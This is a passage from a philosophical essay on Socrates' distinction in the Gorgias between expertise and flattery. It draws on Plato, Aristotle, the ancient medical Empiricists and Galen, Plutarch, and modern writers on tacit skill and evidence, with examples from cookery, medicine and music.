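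Plato found other uses for an account in the *Laws*, probably his last work, where an Athenian compares two kinds of doctor (720a–e). Gregorić and Grgić (2006), in *Aristotle's Notion of Experience*, connect the passage with the *Gorgias*. Slave doctors rely on experience, while free doctors have systematic knowledge, so they can teach apprentices and explain the treatment to patients. The slave doctor hurries between patients, giving orders like a tyrant. The free doctor questions the patient and his family, learns from them, and prescribes a treatment only after persuading the patient to accept it. Later the Athenian imagines a slave doctor laughing at a free one for educating a man who only wants to get well (857c–e). The slave doctor has a point, since understanding a drug does not make it work better. But a patient who understands a drug may keep taking it, and the conversation also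 gives the doctor information he would otherwise miss.

In the *Phaedrus*, Plato describes what an orator would have to know to give an account. The orator must analyse the nature of the soul, as the doctor analyses the nature of the body. In the translation in *The Complete Plato*, Socrates says that a method without analysis is like the groping of a blind man. CriticaLink's *Plato*, a university guide to the dialogue, explains that a doctor has to know how different bodies react to different treatments, and an orator how different souls respond to different kinds of persuasion. Socrates wants the orator to classify souls and speeches, to explain why one kind of speech persuades one kind of soul but not another, and then to recognise these kinds in the people he meets (271a–272a). This last ability must come largely from practice. An orator who had all of this would understand persuasion,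 though he might still use it only to please.

The *Philebus* complicates the contrast, because there Socrates grades the crafts by their precision (55c–59). He says that without counting, measuring and weighing, we would have only guesswork and senses trained by *empeiria* and *tribē*, the two words he used against rhetoric. He ranks building high because builders use rulers, compasses and plumb lines, and music low because a flute player finds the right pitch by guessing. He puts medicine in the same class as music, although in the *Gorgias* medicine is his model of an expertise and flute-playing is the first pursuit he lists as seeking only pleasure.

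Measurement does not provide the explanation that the *Gorgias* demands. A builder can use a plumb line to check that his wall is vertical, but it does not explain why vertical walls stand. It does help him know whether the wall is in a good state, because the result does not depend on whether anyone likes the wall. Plato may have softened his view in other late dialogues too. *The Sophist's Puzzling Epistêmê in the Sophist* argues that in the *Sophist* and the *Statesman* Plato allows even the sophist a kind of know-how, a skill in forming and using judgements.

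### Aristotle on experience and art

Aristotle, who studied under Plato for twenty years, has more respect for experience. In the first chapter of the *Metaphysics*, he approvingly quotes Polus as saying that experience produced art. Gregorić and Grgić point out that in Plato's dialogue Polus instead says that experience makes our life proceed by art. Aristotle's version suits his own theory, in which perception gives rise to memory, many memories of the same thing produce experience, and experience produces art. He even says that some animals have a little experience.

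In Aristotle's medical example, a doctor with experience judges that a certain remedy helped Callias when he had a certain disease, and that it helped Socrates and various others. *Notes on Aristotle's Metaphysics A1-2*, a set of course notes, suggests "pattern recognition" as the nearest English equivalent of experience in this sense. A doctor with art judges that the remedy helps everyone of a certain type who has the disease, such as phlegmatic people with a burning fever. On Gregorić and Grgić's reading, the remedy works on these patients because they are phlegmatic, so a doctor who makes the general judgement also knows why it works.

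Aristotle concedes that experience is in no way inferior to art for practical purposes, and that people with experience succeed more often than people who have theory without it. Doctors treat individuals, such as Callias, and a doctor who knows the general rule but cannot tell whether it applies to Callias will often get the treatment wrong.

Aristotle still considers the person with art wiser, because he knows why the remedy works and can teach others. These are good reasons to admire a doctor and send him students, but a sick person might sensibly prefer the one with experience. The explanation can also be wrong. In Aristotle's example, the doctor with art explains his success by a phlegmatic type of patient, which modern medicine does not recognise. The doctor who only remembered what had helped Callias and Socrates knew less, but he had no false theory to mislead him.

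### Doctors who did without theories

The Empiricists, a medical school that began in the third century BC, held that experience was enough to practise medicine. They accepted obvious causes, such as a blow that causes a wound, but refused to speculate about hidden ones. Their opponents, the Rationalists or Dogmatists, thought a doctor had to reason from symptoms to the hidden causes of disease.

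Galen, later the most influential doctor of the Roman Empire, was a student no older than nineteen when he wrote up both sides of a two-day debate between the schools as an exercise. The resulting work, *On Medical Experience*, survives complete only in Arabic. Kupreeva reconstructs the arguments in *Galen's Empiricist Background*. The Empiricist starts from other crafts. A baker need not understand the nature of seed, and a shoemaker can make good shoes without studying the animals whose skins he cuts. There seems to be no reason why medicine should be different.

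The Empiricist's best argument concerns digestion, of which the Rationalists had six conflicting theories. One denied that digestion occurred, while others compared it to cooking, decay or grinding. Yet the doctors who held these theories agreed about which foods were easy to digest. The Empiricist concludes that this agreement came from experience, since conflicting theories could not account for it. Celsus, a Roman encyclopaedist of the first century AD, reports a similar argument, which Jeremy Howick quotes at length in the James Lind Library's *Aulus Cornelius Celsus and empirical and dogmatic medicine* (2016). The Empiricists said that if reasoning could make a good doctor, philosophers would be the best doctors, but philosophers have plenty of words and no knowledge of healing.

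The digestion argument gives convincing evidence that these doctors did not get their dietary advice from their theories. But it cannot show that a correct theory would be useless, since none of them had one to try.

The Rationalists replied that observation alone would not tell a doctor what to observe. No two patients are exactly alike, and countless things happen to each before a recovery. Without some idea of causes, a doctor cannot tell which of those things helped. Even the order of symptoms may matter. According to Galen's Rationalist, lethargy is a bad sign when it follows convulsions but no sign of death when it precedes them. A doctor without a theory must memorise every such sequence.

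The Rationalist also uses a version of the ancient puzzle of the heap. The Empiricists admit that seeing something once does not give a doctor expert knowledge, but claim that seeing it very many times does. The Rationalist asks how many times are needed. If one observation is not enough, and adding one more never turns an insufficient number into a sufficient one, then no number is enough.

The Empiricist answers that expert experience consists of knowing how often a result follows, not of piling up identical observations. The Empiricists distinguished results that follow always, usually, half the time or rarely. A doctor can learn these frequencies only by also counting the cases in which the result did not follow. The Empiricist accuses the Rationalists of neglecting this step. For example, they observe that rockfish is easier to digest than beef and hurry to explain why, although some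 people digest beef more easily.

His example of a drug trial shows how a few cases can mislead. Suppose that a drug helps two hundred people and harms twenty. If a doctor's first six patients included three from each group, he would think the drug as likely to harm as to help. With these numbers, and patients arriving at random, that would happen only about once in a hundred times, but the doctor cannot tell whether it has happened to him. He therefore has to see many more patients before he can judge the drug.

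Kupreeva thinks this answer solves the puzzle. It does refute the idea that experience is a collection of identical cases, and the Empiricist's standard is much stricter than the "memory of what is wont to result" that Socrates allows the cook. A doctor still has to decide how many cases are enough, but the lack of an exact number doesn't mean that a thousand cases teach him no more than one.

New diseases are a harder problem for the Empiricists. Celsus reports the Rationalists' objection that experience can't guide a doctor in treating a disease nobody has seen before. The Empiricists answered that an experienced doctor can try whatever worked in a similar case. They called this practised experience, *tribikē*, from the same root as the *tribē* that Socrates used as an insult. But a new disease will resemble many old ones in different respects, and the doctor has to know which resemblances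 matter. Experience can teach him this too, but with a correct theory he would learn it faster and lose fewer patients.

In *On the Sects*, a later introduction to the medical schools, Galen distinguishes milder and harsher versions of the Rationalists' criticism. Asclepiades held that people could discover nothing through experience. Erasistratus conceded that they could discover simple remedies for simple complaints, such as purslane for numbed teeth. Others accepted that people could also discover complex remedies this way, but complained that the process was unmethodical and endless. This last criticism is the most plausible, and those who make it concede that people can find real cures without an account. Galen thought that doctors had discovered medicine by reason together with experience and still needed both. Most Rationalists would not have objected, since Celsus reports that they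 tested their conjectures against experience.

### Skill without words

Socrates assumes that people who understand their work can explain what they understand. Modern philosophers have often doubted this. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. Consulting a rule can itself be done intelligently or stupidly, so doing it intelligently would require consulting another rule first, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle's argument shows that skill cannot consist entirely of explanations, but it leaves open whether a skilled person should also be able to give one.

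Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, discussed the skill of cycling in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns to the right, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorized it would still fall off.

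In the cyclist's case an account exists, but other people have it. This is common in modern medicine, where a nurse can give an injection correctly because a pharmacologist understands the drug, and patients are no worse off if the nurse can't explain how it works. Socrates always questions the practitioner in front of him, so he tends to miss this possibility. He could reasonably reply that nobody else had an account of rhetoric either.

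The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein considered when to trust people who cannot explain their judgements. They had reached opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without knowing how, while Kahneman had focused on confident professionals who made poor predictions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation contains regular cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound.

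Learning from experience requires feedback, which helps to explain why Socrates associates experience with pleasure. A cook sees at once whether his guests like the food, and he can try again the next day. A doctor who gives bad advice about diet may wait twenty years for the results, and even then be unable to tell which illnesses he caused. An orator hears the applause the same afternoon, but the citizens may take a decade to find out whether the war he recommended did them any good, and they cannot fight it again to compare. Practice alone can therefore make someone very good at pleasing people, but it is usually not enough to make him good at benefiting them.

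### Cures without explanations and explanations without cures

Unlike the village healer, a doctor might have an elaborate theory of fever but derive from it a treatment that cures nobody. Whether Socrates would call this doctor an expert depends on whether the account has to be true. If a false account is enough, the doctor is an expert, and Gorgias could become one too by inventing a theory of persuasion. If the account must be true, few Greek doctors were experts, because most of their theories of disease were false. Socrates presumably wants a true account. In that case his doctor is an ideal, and most actual Greek doctors fail his test, as do the orators he criticises.

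In the James Lind Library article, Howick lists treatments that people had good evidence for long before they understood the mechanism, including fruit and vegetables against scurvy, unpolished rice against beriberi, and putting babies to sleep on their backs. He thinks that refusing to use them until someone had explained how they worked would have done great harm. He also objects to the claim by the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson that scientists need evidence of a mechanism to establish a cause. Howick says this claim leads them to deny that Ignaz Semmelweis knew that hand-washing had prevented deaths from childbed fever, because Semmelweis had strong figures but no acceptable mechanism.

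The treatments Howick cites all turned out well, but careful observers have also reached wrong conclusions. He quotes the Persian doctor al-Razi, who around 900 bled one group of patients with early signs of meningitis and deliberately did not bleed another. All the patients he had not bled developed the disease. As Howick says, this was an early comparison that made no appeal to theory, but it supported bloodletting, which modern doctors would not use for meningitis. Observation can replace an explanation only if there are enough cases and the groups are alike in other respects.

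Even a sound remedy can fail if nobody knows why it works. By the early nineteenth century the British navy had largely eliminated scurvy with lemon juice. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which seemed equivalent but contain much less vitamin C. Few people noticed the difference, because steamships had shortened most voyages. Then scurvy crippled an Arctic expedition in 1875, although the crews had taken lime juice daily on board, and some doctors began to doubt that citrus fruit prevented the disease. This is close to what Socrates describes in the *Meno*, since the navy had a true opinion about lemons and lost it because nobody could explain why they worked.

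An account is mainly evidence that an expert will cope when circumstances change, a remedy runs out, or a patient is unlike the previous ones. It is much weaker evidence that the treatment works, because people can invent plausible explanations for almost anything. We can do without an account when the results are plain and fairly quick, someone has compared enough cases, and the next case resembles them. Scurvy on long voyages met these conditions for decades, but advice to a city about war and peace almost never does.

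Knowledge of the good state is harder to do without than knowledge of the object or of how the procedures work, because anyone who counts successes has to know what a success is. Doctors used to give patients drugs after heart attacks to suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular beats were dangerous, so suppressing them should have saved lives. The drugs did suppress them, and a doctor who judged by the heartbeat alone would have counted each treatment as a success. But Howick reports that in clinical trials that counted deaths, the drugs increased mortality.

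An Empiricist with perfect records can make the same mistake. He and the cook both remember what usually follows from what they give people, and neither claims to know the hidden cause. The Empiricist is a doctor because he counts recoveries, while the cook counts satisfied guests.

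## Aiming at the good: what makes a practice flattery

Socrates calls cookery flattery because of what it aims at, even though a cook who counts satisfied guests has done nothing obviously shameful. It is hard to say whether that aim lies in the cook's motives, in cookery as a practice, or in the way cooks tell success from failure.

### What counts as flattery

The descriptions of flattery that Socrates gives Polus (464c–465a) and Callicles (501b–c) together make a definition with three parts:

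- it gratifies people;
- it disregards whether they end up better or worse;
- it passes for an expertise that benefits them.

Disregard is different from ill will. A man who hides poison in honey is not a flatterer in this sense, because he has considered his guest's welfare and means to harm it. The cook gives it no thought, and may even do good by luck, since a soup he made only for its taste might be what an invalid needs.

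The description Socrates gives Callicles leaves out the pretence. Right after it, he gives flute-playing and harp-playing in contests as examples, though harpists don't pretend to be doctors. Perhaps he takes the pretence for granted by then, or perhaps he has widened the charge. The pretence is worth keeping in the definition because it makes flattery much more dangerous. A confectioner who admits that her sweets rot teeth leaves her customers free to see a dentist. If she sells the sweets as a tonic, some customers will take them instead of medicine. Without the pretence, the charge is much milder and covers almost every amusement.

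### Motive, practice or standard of success

A speaker's motive doesn't always show whether a practice is flattery, though Socrates encourages us to look for the aim there when he says that his own speeches aim at what is best and not at gratification (521d). A doctor might loathe his patients and work only for the fees, but prescribe what will cure them because cured patients pay. A cook might adore his family and assume that whatever they enjoy must be good for them. Judged by motive, the cook comes out better than the doctor, but Socrates would surely still call the doctor's work medicine and the cook's work flattery.

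We might say instead that the aim belongs to the practice. Medicine exists to heal and cookery to please, whatever a particular doctor or cook wants. On this view a greedy doctor can still be practising medicine, which suits Socrates' habit of comparing practices rather than people. But the aim we find depends on how we describe the practice. Cookery keeps people alive as well as pleasing them. A hospital cook who follows a doctor's instructions could be practising cookery or a branch of medicine, and what the cook does doesn't determine which.

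It is more useful to ask what the practitioner would count as a failure. By the usual standard of cookery, a dinner that everyone enjoys is a success, even if the rich food makes half the guests ill a month later. A doctor whose patient dies has failed, even if the patient enjoyed the treatment and the doctor regrets only the lost fee. We can often tell which standard people use from what makes them change their methods. A cook changes a recipe when plates come back full, and a doctor changes a prescription when a fever persists. With the hospital cook, we need to know whether she changes her meals when patients leave them uneaten or when the patients' health doesn't improve.

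Socrates never separates these three ways of understanding an aim, so understanding it as the standard of success is partly a repair to his argument. But this reading fits the cases well and avoids treating every mistaken doctor as a flatterer. The doctors who suppressed irregular heartbeats with drugs that increased mortality used a bad measure of health, but they were trying to measure health, not enjoyment. Motive still matters when we decide whom to blame, so we can call the loving cook's dinners flattery, in Socrates' sense, without thinking him a bad man.

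### If everyone acts for the sake of the good

Soon after Socrates accuses orators of ignoring the best, he tells Polus that whatever people do, they do for the sake of the good (468b), which seems to contradict the accusation. The claim is part of his argument that orators and tyrants have very little power. He says that people do neutral things, such as walking or sailing, for the sake of good things, and that they wish for the good things rather than the walking or sailing. So an orator who gets a man exiled or put to death does it because he thinks it better for himself. If it is really worse for the orator, he has done what he saw fit but not what he wished. But if everyone acts for the sake of the good, then cooks and orators do too, and it is unclear what sets Socrates apart from them.

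Much of the puzzle disappears once we ask whose good is in question. The man who exiles his enemy is thinking of his own good, but the charge of flattery concerns the good of the people a practice serves. An orator who tells the Athenians what they want to hear, because a grateful public will make him rich, pursues his own good and neglects theirs.

The harder case is an orator who wishes his audience well and believes, as Callicles claimed to, that pleasure is the good. He pleases them for their own sake, so he seems to aim at their good as sincerely as Socrates does.

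Shaw compares three ways to distinguish Socrates from such a person. Benson suggests that Socrates alone acts for the best because he alone sees that he and everyone else lack the good, which is knowledge. Shaw replies that a hedonist could also notice that people lack pleasure, which he takes to be the good, and try to supply it. Socrates would not say that this man was acting for the best, because the man is wrong about what the good is.

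Taylor suggests that Socrates alone cares for the good of his fellow citizens. Shaw thinks this is false if it means that nobody else wants the citizens to have what he himself believes is good for them. It may be true that nobody else cares whether they get what is really good for them, but then Socrates differs in understanding the good better, not in caring more.

Another answer is that people aim at whatever they reliably produce. This is one way to read Socrates' joke that Meles, a harp-player whose singing pained his audience, did not even aim at pleasure (502a). Shaw rejects this answer too, because Socrates' conversations reliably entertained people but did not reliably make them good, so Socrates himself would be a flatterer.

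Shaw concludes that Socrates has a superior grasp of the good that falls short of knowledge. According to Shaw, a divine voice had warned Socrates since childhood whenever he was about to do wrong, and Socrates arrived at true and consistent beliefs about value by examining these warnings. Shaw assembles this account from several dialogues, and a reader who doubts the voice will want another explanation of how Socrates came to be right.

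Making the difference one of understanding also creates two problems. First, the well-meaning hedonist becomes a flatterer because of a philosophical mistake, and it seems harsh to call that shameful. Second, the charge about aim starts to overlap with the charge about knowledge, since an expert's account already had to include the good state of what he treats.

The wording at 501b suggests something less demanding. Socrates says there that flatterers do not inquire which pleasures are better and which are worse. He does inquire, and he is willing to annoy people over the answer. He can do this without knowing what the good is and without a divine voice. A hedonist who had examined the question carefully and still thought pleasure was the good might harm his audience, but it would be unfair to say he had no regard for better and worse. Callicles was not this kind of hedonist, since he gave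 up his hedonism after a few pages of questions.

### Doctors, shepherds and wages

In the first book of Plato's *Republic* (trans. Shorey, 1930), Socrates defends a much stronger claim, that every expertise as such serves what it treats. His opponent Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, says that justice is the advantage of the stronger. Socrates gets him to admit that rulers sometimes mistake their own advantage and give orders that harm themselves. Thrasymachus replies that, in precise language, a doctor who makes a mistake about a patient is not a doctor in respect of that mistake, and a ruler never errs.

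Socrates accepts this and asks whether the doctor in the precise sense is a moneymaker or a healer of the sick. Thrasymachus says that he is a healer. The argument then goes roughly as follows (341c–342e):

1. Each expertise exists to provide what is advantageous for something. People invented medicine because the body is defective and needs it.
2. An expertise, in the precise sense, has no defects, so it needs nothing for itself.
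3. So an expertise seeks only the advantage of what it treats. Medicine seeks the advantage of the body, and horsemanship that of horses.
4. An expertise rules over what it treats.
5. So a ruler, in the precise sense, seeks the advantage of the people he rules.

Thrasymachus asks Socrates whether he has a nurse, because she lets him go about with a runny nose and has not taught him to tell a shepherd from a sheep. He says that shepherds fatten their sheep for the good of their masters and themselves, and that rulers think of their subjects in the same way.

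Socrates answers that Thrasymachus has stopped speaking precisely. A shepherd as such considers only what is best for the sheep. If he is thinking of dinner, he is acting as a banqueter, and if he is thinking of the price, as a moneymaker. Socrates then treats wage-earning as an art of its own (346a–e). A pilot whose health improves at sea is not practising medicine, and a doctor who takes a fee is practising two arts, medicine, which produces health, and wage-earning, which produces the fee. If he works for nothing, he still benefits the patient. Socrates thinks this also explains why rulers demand wages, since ruling as such benefits only the ruled. The wage may be money, honour, or a penalty for refusing, and the chief penalty is being ruled by someone worse.

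The separation of medicine from wage-earning is the best part of the argument. It explains why a greedy doctor is not a flatterer so long as his greed does not affect the treatment. Once he prescribes pleasant but useless syrups because patients come back for them, he is choosing treatments for the fee when he should be choosing them on medical grounds. Although he still sees patients and is called a doctor, on Socrates' terms he has stopped practising medicine.

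The third step is much weaker. If medicine needs nothing for itself, then it doesn't serve itself, but it doesn't follow that it serves the body, because it could serve somebody else. Thrasymachus makes this point with the shepherd, who looks after his sheep for the benefit of whoever eats them. Likewise, a butcher does the ox no good, and a shoemaker works on leather to benefit the customer. Socrates' favourite example, medicine, hides this difficulty because the patient is both the thing treated and the person served.

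Socrates can define a shepherd as someone who seeks only the good of sheep. In his notes to the translation, Paul Shorey defends this as a fair retort, because Thrasymachus had brought in the ideal, infallible ruler and could not then go back to ordinary ones. That defense seems right about the debate, but it tells us little about actual shepherds, who feed their sheep well and protect them from wolves until the day of slaughter. Thrasymachus' example also illustrates flattery rather well, because the sheep enjoy nearly everything the shepherd does for them and would probably want to keep him, although he is not raising them for their own good.

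Plato may not have believed that every expertise (*technē*) seeks the good of what it treats. Hulme Kozey points out in *The Good-Directedness of Τέχνη and the Status of Rhetoric* that he treats piracy as a *technē* in the *Sophist*, and neutral practices such as drama as *technai* elsewhere. She argues that even in the *Gorgias*, rhetoric fails to be an expertise only because it cannot give an account, though she acknowledges that most commentators think the *Gorgias* also requires an expertise to aim at something good.

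At 465a Socrates gives separate grounds for the two charges, which favours Hulme Kozey's reading. But at 501b he describes the "artistic" occupations concerned with the soul as those with forethought for its best advantage, which sounds like a condition on being an art. Her reading has the advantage of keeping the two charges apart and allowing for an expert flatterer. The other reading rules one out by definition, though a person who had every skill of an expert and used it only to please would be just as effective.

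### The food chemist and the quack

Suppose a chemist designs snacks for a company. She knows how salt, fat and sugar affect the palate, why a crisp that melts quickly leaves people wanting another, and how to keep a flavour from becoming tiresome. She can predict how much of a new snack people will eat, and her company judges her work by sales.

She may understand health as well as pleasure, since knowing when people have had enough would help her keep them eating past that point. Suppose she knows as much about nutrition as any doctor but leaves it out of her designs because nobody is asking her about it. Then even if a full account has to include the good state of the body, she meets the account condition and still fails the aim condition.

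Socrates might doubt that such a person is possible, because he argues in the *Protagoras* that people who know what is good do not choose something worse. But that argument is about what is good for the person choosing, whereas the chemist knows what is good for her customers. Socrates would have to add that she harms herself by neglecting them, which fits his belief that wrongdoing damages the wrongdoer's soul. If he is right, she is ignorant of something important about her own soul, but not about snacks or bodies.

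Now suppose a second chemist, with the same training, makes food for hospital patients who have lost their appetite. She uses the same tricks with salt and texture, and her food is just as hard to resist. But she judges it by whether the patients regain their strength, and drops a popular dish if it does not help them. She is not a flatterer, even though her food gives as much pleasure.

The two conditions produce four cases:

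| | Seeks people's good state | Seeks only to please them |
|---|---|---|
| **Has an account** | Socrates' doctor, the hospital chemist | The snack chemist |
| **Has no account** | The village healer, the well-meaning quack | Socrates' cook |

The healer and the quack fall in the same class because both want to cure people and neither can explain how. The healer's bark brings down fevers, while the quack's remedies do nothing or make people worse. So to tell how patients will fare, we need to know a practitioner's results as well as their aim and account.

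Shaw imagines someone who attempts medicine without expertise, aims at her patients' health and orders painful treatments. Socrates had predicted that a jury of children would convict a doctor if a cook accused him, because the doctor's remedies hurt. Shaw points out that they would convict this woman too, since children cannot distinguish real medicine from painful quackery. Her case shows that severity is not a sign of benefit, although Socrates' contrast between bitter medicine and sweet food can make it look like one.

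A quack with good intentions can also end up in the cook's position eventually. Socrates thinks it senseless to practise medicine in public before curing anyone in private (514d–e), so he expects people who want to heal to find out whether they can. Suppose the quack never asks what became of his patients, but keeps their letters of thanks and makes more of whichever remedy brings in the most letters. He may care about his patients as much as ever, but he now judges his work by how much it pleases them, as the cook does.

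### Friends and flatterers

Hosts and teachers often try to please people without being flatterers. In *Nicomachean Ethics* IV.6, Aristotle describes an unnamed social virtue between two faults. He says that obsequious people praise everything and never oppose anyone, because they think they have a duty to cause no pain, while churlish people oppose everything and do not care whom they hurt. A person with the virtue likes giving pleasure for its own sake, but will cause a small pain when something honourable or useful is at stake, or for the sake of a greater pleasure later.

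This helps define flattery by showing how someone can have regard for better and worse without always thinking about benefit. A host can pour wine simply because his guests enjoy it, provided he would stop if one of them had to ride home in the dark. The virtuous person also treats close friends differently from strangers, which leaves room for tact. He may need to tell a friend something that it isn't his place to tell a stranger.

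Aristotle uses the word "flatterer" more narrowly than Socrates does. Aristotle's flatterer makes himself pleasant to get money or what money buys, while someone who does so without wanting anything in return is only obsequious, or "too nice" in one modernised edition. Socrates would call both of them flatterers if neither cared what happened to the people they pleased. Aristotle's distinction helps predict behaviour, since the man who wants money will leave when it runs out. It matters less to the listener, because undeserved praise is just as misleading when the person giving it has no motive of gain. The daughter who told her father that his bad poems were wonderful would be neither a flatterer nor obsequious by Aristotle's definitions, since she wanted nothing from him and told one kind lie, whereas obsequious people praise everything.

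Plutarch, a Greek biographer and essayist who wrote around AD 100, wrote an essay on the problem, *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to tell a flatterer from a friend"). Friends also give pleasure and praise, so neither is enough to identify a flatterer. Plutarch compares perfume, which is made only for its smell, with a medicine whose sweet smell is incidental to what it does. A friend is like a doctor who aims at the patient's recovery and prescribes fragrant saffron or a foul-smelling drug as the case requires.

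Encouragement passes this test. Plutarch's example is from the *Iliad*, where Agamemnon praises the archer Teucer and tells him to keep shooting as he has been. The praise is true and meant to improve the next shot. Plutarch thinks an ugly man told he is handsome will not believe it for long or suffer much from it. He thinks it far worse to praise people's vices as virtues, as flatterers did when they told the tyrants of Sicily that their cruelty was hatred of wickedness. Plutarch compares such praise to stealing seed-corn, because it spoils the character from which later actions grow.

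Plutarch suggests testing a supposed friend by seeing whether he praises the same conduct in other people, whether he praises us when we are absent, and whether he calls deliberately absurd advice excellent. The last test would expose a clumsy flatterer, but a clever one could object to the absurd advice and save his agreement for something that mattered. Plutarch knows that such people exist, and says that the man to guard against is the one who does not seem to flatter and would deny it.

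His oddest case concerns King Mithridates, who fancied himself a doctor. Some of his companions volunteered to let him cut and cauterise them, and he took their confidence as proof of his skill. Socrates used cutting and burning as his standard examples of treatment that helps without pleasing, but these patients put up with both to please the doctor.

Plutarch also warns against being harsh to prove one's honesty. Frankness at the wrong moment hurts people without helping them and may drive them to a flatterer for comfort. He thinks harshness is the most shameful way to avoid being called a flatterer, and compares those who use it to the freed slave in a comedy who thinks that abusing people is the same as speaking to them as an equal.

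## Whether cookery, music and poetry only please

When Socrates repeats to Callicles his charge that cookery is flattery, he extends it to flute-playing, harp-playing in contests, choral song and tragedy. Callicles agrees to each within a line or two, mainly to end the conversation. Most Athenians would have objected more, since music and poetry were part of their worship and their sons' education.

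### The cook's fish

Möbus, in *Socrates on Cookery and Rhetoric*, argues that some English translators are wrong to make Socrates' cook a pastry chef, and that this distorts the comparison with rhetoric. Because nobody needs pastry, the translation makes it easy to accept that cookery only pleases. The Greek word is *opsopoiia*, the making of *opson*, which was whatever people ate with their bread, such as salt, an onion, cheese or an expensive fish. The bread was usually poor barley bread, and the *opson* made it palatable. Möbus compares an Ethiopian meal, in which people pick up stew with pieces of sour flatbread.

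Möbus thinks that Socrates regards speeches as something Athens needed, like the food people need besides bread, and not as a luxury like pastry, which a city might be better off without. On her reading, the danger came from professionals who prepared speeches to please as much as possible. She also infers that there could be a good kind of cookery, which would help medicine by making healthy meals taste nice.

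There is some support for this at 517e–518a, where Socrates says that medicine and gymnastics ought to rule over bakers, cooks and weavers and use their products. But the cook remains a servant who, unlike the doctor, does not know which foods are wholesome. A cook could therefore do good under supervision without any expertise of her own, which is a weaker conclusion than Möbus wants.

Callicles has put forward Pericles, Themistocles and others as good statesmen. Socrates compares this to being asked for the best trainers of the body and naming Thearion the baker, Mithaecus the author of a Sicilian cookbook, and Sarambus the wine merchant (518b). Such men, he says, fatten their customers, who eventually fall ill and lose even the flesh they started with. By then the customers have forgotten the cause, so they blame whoever happens to be advising them and go on praising the caterers.

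Thearion is a problem for Möbus because he made bread. If Socrates' complaint also covers the staple food, it cannot depend on anything peculiar to *opson*. But Thearion's inclusion confirms her main point, that Socrates is criticising people who supply necessities.

Mithaecus' book may have been the first widely distributed Greek cookbook. One recipe survives, for a ribbon-shaped fish. The instructions are to gut, behead, rinse and slice the fish, then add cheese and oil, with no reason given for any step and no mention of who ought to eat the dish. The recipe is an excellent example of what Socrates calls a knack, but it would be unfair to judge Mithaecus by one recipe. Möbus notes that cookbooks imitated the instructions written for other crafts, including medicine, and a doctor's prescription can be just as bare.

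Greek doctors also took a close interest in cooking. The followers of Hippocrates divided medicine into surgery, drugs and regimen, which covered food, exercise and baths. Their treatise *Regimen in Acute Diseases* discusses when to give a patient barley gruel whole and when to strain it. *On Ancient Medicine* claims that medicine began with cooking. It says early humans ate raw and strong foods as animals do, and many sickened or died, until people learned to boil, bake and mix their food to suit their constitutions. The writer thinks "medicine" is the right name for this discovery.

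This history is guesswork, but it is a plausible alternative to Socrates' story, in which medicine comes first and flattery disguises itself as medicine. Cooking makes many foods safer and easier to digest. Someone who bakes bread because raw grain gives her children stomach ache judges her success as a doctor would, whether or not she can explain digestion.

Socrates' better complaint about delicious food is that it gets people to eat more than they need. In his recollections of Socrates, the historian Xenophon says that he warned his friends against foods that "persuade" people to eat when they are not hungry, a word that suits the comparison with orators. Xenophon also describes a dinner at which Socrates noticed a young man eating his *opson* without bread and asked the company what to call such a person. When the young man took some bread, Socrates told the diners nearby to watch whether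 he used the bread as *opson* or the *opson* as bread.

In the second book of the *Republic*, Socrates designs a simple city whose citizens seem to live on bread and barley cakes. Glaucon objects that they have no *opson*, the food eaten with bread. Socrates grants them salt, olives, cheese, boiled roots and vegetables, and Glaucon says this is a diet for pigs. Socrates agrees to add luxuries, but warns that the city will then need more doctors and will have to go to war with its neighbours for more land.

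Möbus takes this to mean that a rich diet actually produces disorder, first in the eater and then in the city. The claim about the eater is believable. Xenophon's Socrates says that a man used to many dishes feels deprived when he gets only one, and the snack industry depends on something similar. The claim about the city needs more evidence than the ancient stories about greedy eaters. In one, they spit on the fish so that nobody else will want it, which is disgusting but doesn't show that rich food causes political disorder.

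### Cinesias and his father

The flute in Lamb's translation was a reed pipe that sounded more like an oboe. Socrates' choral examples include dithyrambs, songs in honour of the god Dionysus. He asks Callicles whether Cinesias, who composed dithyrambs, cares if his songs improve anyone, and Callicles does not think so. Cinesias was an easy target. According to a note in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3* (1925), the comic poet Aristophanes ridiculed his extravagant style, and in the *Birds* Cinesias asks for wings so that he can collect musical preludes from the clouds.

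Meles, the father of Cinesias, sang so painfully that Socrates joked he did not even aim at pleasure. More likely, Meles aimed at it and failed, as a bad cook does. His failure to please also doesn't show that he improved anybody, because music can be both unpleasant and useless.

Socrates concludes from these two men that people invented all singing to the harp and all dithyrambs for pleasure. A father and son are a small sample, and why people invented something does not settle why they use it now. The claim is also not obviously true of dithyrambs, which Athenians sang at a religious festival where pleasing the crowd was at most one purpose.

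Plato gives music a far more serious job in the third book of the *Republic*, where Socrates says that rhythm and harmony sink deeper into the soul than anything else. A boy brought up on the right music will dislike what is ugly before he is old enough to understand why, and will welcome the explanation when it comes (401d–402a). Socrates therefore rejects the musical modes (the scales on which the Greeks based their melodies) that are mournful or suited to drinking parties. He keeps the Dorian and the Phrygian, which he associates with courage in danger and moderation in peace. He also keeps the harp but bans the pipes.

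So Socrates counts playing this instrument as flattery in the *Gorgias* but makes the instrument part of a good education in the *Republic*. The two passages are consistent if the phrase "in the contests" limits his criticism to competitive playing. A harpist who plays for a prize has to please the audience, while a music teacher can choose tunes for their effect on the pupil.

The teacher still has to know what effect the music will have, and it is doubtful that they do. Aristotle also believed that music shapes character, but he thought that the Phrygian mode stirred people into a frenzy. He criticised the Socrates of the *Republic*, who associated the mode with moderation, for keeping it while banning the pipes, which Aristotle thought had the same effect. Since two such confident authorities disagreed about the same mode, it is hard to believe that either had an account of how music works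 on the soul.

If music does shape character, the charge that it is flattery becomes more serious. A tune that could make a boy brave could presumably also make him soft, and a composer who thinks only about applause has no reason to notice which effect his music has.

### Who should judge a performance

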